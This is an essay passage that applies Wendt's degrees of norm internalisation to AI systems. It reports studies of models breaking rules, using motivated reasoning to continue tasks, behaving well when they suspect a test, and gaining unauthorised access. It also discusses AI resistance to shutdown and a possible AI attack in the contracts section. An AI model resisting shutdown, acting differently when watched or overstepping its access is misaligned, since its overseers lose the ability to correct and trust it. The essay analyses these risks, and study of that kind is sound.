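The models' reasons for holding back are more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and read the reasoning they wrote before acting. When five of the models held back, they mostly wrote that the action would be harmful or outside the task. The other three, including Mythos 5, mostly cited practical obstacles. An actor that holds back only because of a practical obstacle has not internalised a norm against the action. The five seem closer to having internalised one, but their written reasoning may not show what drove their behaviour.

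The models' suspicions also make the results hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models broke the rules much less often than Mythos 5, but they also wrote more often that they might be in an alignment test. They may have behaved well because they expected someone to check, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this. Models that suspected the whole environment was simulated may have broken rules they would keep with real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in most runs that the results it received were fabricated.

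Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that its target was not a real person. Its reasons were frequently invalid, and the invalid ones always supported that conclusion, which let it continue the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured it by rewarding completed tasks. European governments likewise kept their rules about sovereignty while deciding that the peoples they wanted to conquer did not qualify for it. A norm protects people only if the stronger party applies it to them, and the stronger party may have reasons not to. Training a model to value a rule more highly would not solve this if the model could still decide whom the rule covers.

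Other evidence is more favourable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when they worked as coding assistants, and confirmed no case of it. Some models often refused the tasks, but people can respond to an open refusal, whereas sabotage deceives them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In all four, testers had mistakenly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents of similar severity. This suggests that serious breaches are rare, but in most of those records the model probably had neither the means nor a reason to commit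 one. As with states that respect sovereignty, a high rate of compliance does not show why the models comply.

#### METR's review

AI systems may be safe at present more because their abilities are limited than because they show restraint. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and relied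 only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

An actor that is unable to break a norm does not comply with it at any of Wendt's degrees of internalization. Denmark lacks the power to conquer Germany, so the fact that it hasn't done so is not evidence that it respects sovereignty. Similarly, if Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the low risk from AI systems so far is only weak evidence of how more capable systems would behave. People would also need more evidence before trusting those systems, because they could do more harm if they betrayed that trust.

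### Language models in an anarchy

Experimenters can also put language models into games that have no enforcer. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin 2026), four models played a simple version of the security dilemma. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers. Attacking a peaceful opponent was best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing was worst.

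In the basic version, two copies of the same model played without knowing how many rounds there would be. Chupilkin changed one condition at a time by adding a third player, announcing that the game would last exactly ten rounds, or letting the players send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack. Some figures for individual models were calculated from the models' averages and the differences he reports between versions.

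| Model | Two players, length unknown | Three players | Ten rounds announced | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

The standard explanation for the effect of announcing the length is that a player in the tenth round has no future cooperation to protect, so it does better by attacking no matter what the other player does. Both players can foresee this, so restraint in the ninth round cannot secure peace in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Gemini and GPT-5 wrote out versions of this argument before they attacked.

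Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in 20 games of the basic version, but it attacked in every game when the game's length was announced. The basic version alone might suggest that it had internalised a norm against attacking. However, its stated reason for restraint in that version was to keep a stream of good outcomes going, which is a second-degree reason, and the announcement removed that reason.

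Attacking in a game does not show that a model lacks a norm against violence, because nobody gets hurt. The instructions also told the models which outcomes to prefer, so the experiment could not show what they would have wanted without being told, which is what Wendt's degrees concern. Their training data probably included a great deal about such games, so they may have repeated textbook reasoning. Chupilkin warns against treating the models' written reasoning as direct evidence of their motives, and presents the experiment as a way to probe theories rather than to predict how states behave.

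Wendt's learning process also had little chance to work in these games. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round, before either player had seen the other act. First-round attacks fell from 51 games to 33 when messages were allowed, which is surprising because, as Chupilkin describes the rules, players could not read each other's messages until the second round. The prospect of talking, or the mention of it in the instructions, must have made the difference. When the first round passed peacefully, some players tried to build on that. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack a round in advance, a rule that would have removed the fear of surprise if both had kept it.

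### Peace through contracts

If developers cannot be sure that a system has taken in a norm, they could try to make peace serve its interests. Salib and Goldstein start from present law, which treats AI systems as property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain a capable system that shares only 40 percent of its goals if it could have one that shares 80 percent. The system has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating means disabling the other side. The threat of punishment does little to deter a system that already expects shutdown, because it has almost nothing to lose.

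They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A system might sell a new medicine in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each exchange would leave both sides slightly better off, and a side that attacked would lose all future exchanges. Once systems owned property, courts could also deter them with fines. A shorter version of the argument in Lawfare points out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states. They reject the apparently simple solution of giving AI systems a right not to be shut down, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful, and because it would help one side roughly as much as it hurt the other.

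This design relies on self-interest, Wendt's second degree. It would create a relationship closest to rivalry, because each side would recognise the other's legal standing without expecting help. The relationship would be only partly anarchic. Courts could enforce a contract for a medicine, but Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce an agreement between people and AI systems not to destroy each other. Peace between them would last only while both sides thought it worth keeping.

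It therefore depends on people having something to sell, which is doubtful if rulers and firms can eventually do without them. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can design 100 machine parts or inspect 50, while a person can design 1 or inspect 5. The system is better at both jobs. But if the person spends an hour inspecting 5 parts, the system saves six minutes, in which it can design 10 more. The system gains if it pays the person less than those 10 designs are worth. But in this example the person's hour is never worth more than six minutes of the system's time, so if running more copies of the system becomes very cheap, the wage could fall below what a person needs to live on.

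Peace could end before that. Suppose trade with people is worth 2 points a year to the system, and seizing everything they own would be worth 30 points once. If the trade has no foreseeable end and a 95 percent chance of continuing each year, it is worth 40 points in total, and the system does better by keeping the peace. If trade falls to 1 point a year, the total is 20, and the system does better by attacking. It also does better by attacking if trade stays at 2 points a year but both sides can see that people will have nothing to offer after ten years, because the remaining trade is worth at most 20. People who understood this would have reason to act first, much as Chupilkin's models attacked long before the final round. Salib and Goldstein argue that people will have something to offer for much longer than many expect, but their design works only if the end is far off or hard to foresee.

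Wendt would add that years of trade might change what the parties want. That seems possible for the people, but for the AI systems it would depend on whether someone trained them on the experience, and on who did.

### Human authority

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, takes the opposite approach. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027 onwards. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft places human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get around a rule.

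Models get nothing in return for following the code, so it does not rely on their self-interest. It aims at something like the third degree, in which a model gives way because training has disposed it to. People would also keep the power to stop the model, which is first-degree restraint. The rule about failing at a task addresses a weakness AISI found, which was that whether models followed a norm seemed to depend on the task. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

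The roles in this design are unequal, like those of an officer and a subordinate, and none of Wendt's three roles fits them. The relationship is not an anarchy as long as people can enforce their authority. Wendt expects human subordinates to struggle for recognition, but an AI system without a need for esteem would not, so this hierarchy might last longer than one among people. It could still break down if the system had a goal it could not achieve after being shut down.

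The two designs are hard to combine fully. A system that owns property and can sue for harm has some protection from its developer, while Microsoft's code requires a system to accept whatever its developer decides. Which is safer depends largely on how well training works. If training reliably produces models that accept correction, giving them rights adds little to human safety and makes mistakes harder to reverse. But if the models accept correction only while someone is watching, their developers may not find out until the models are strong enough to refuse, and will have given them no stake in keeping the peace.
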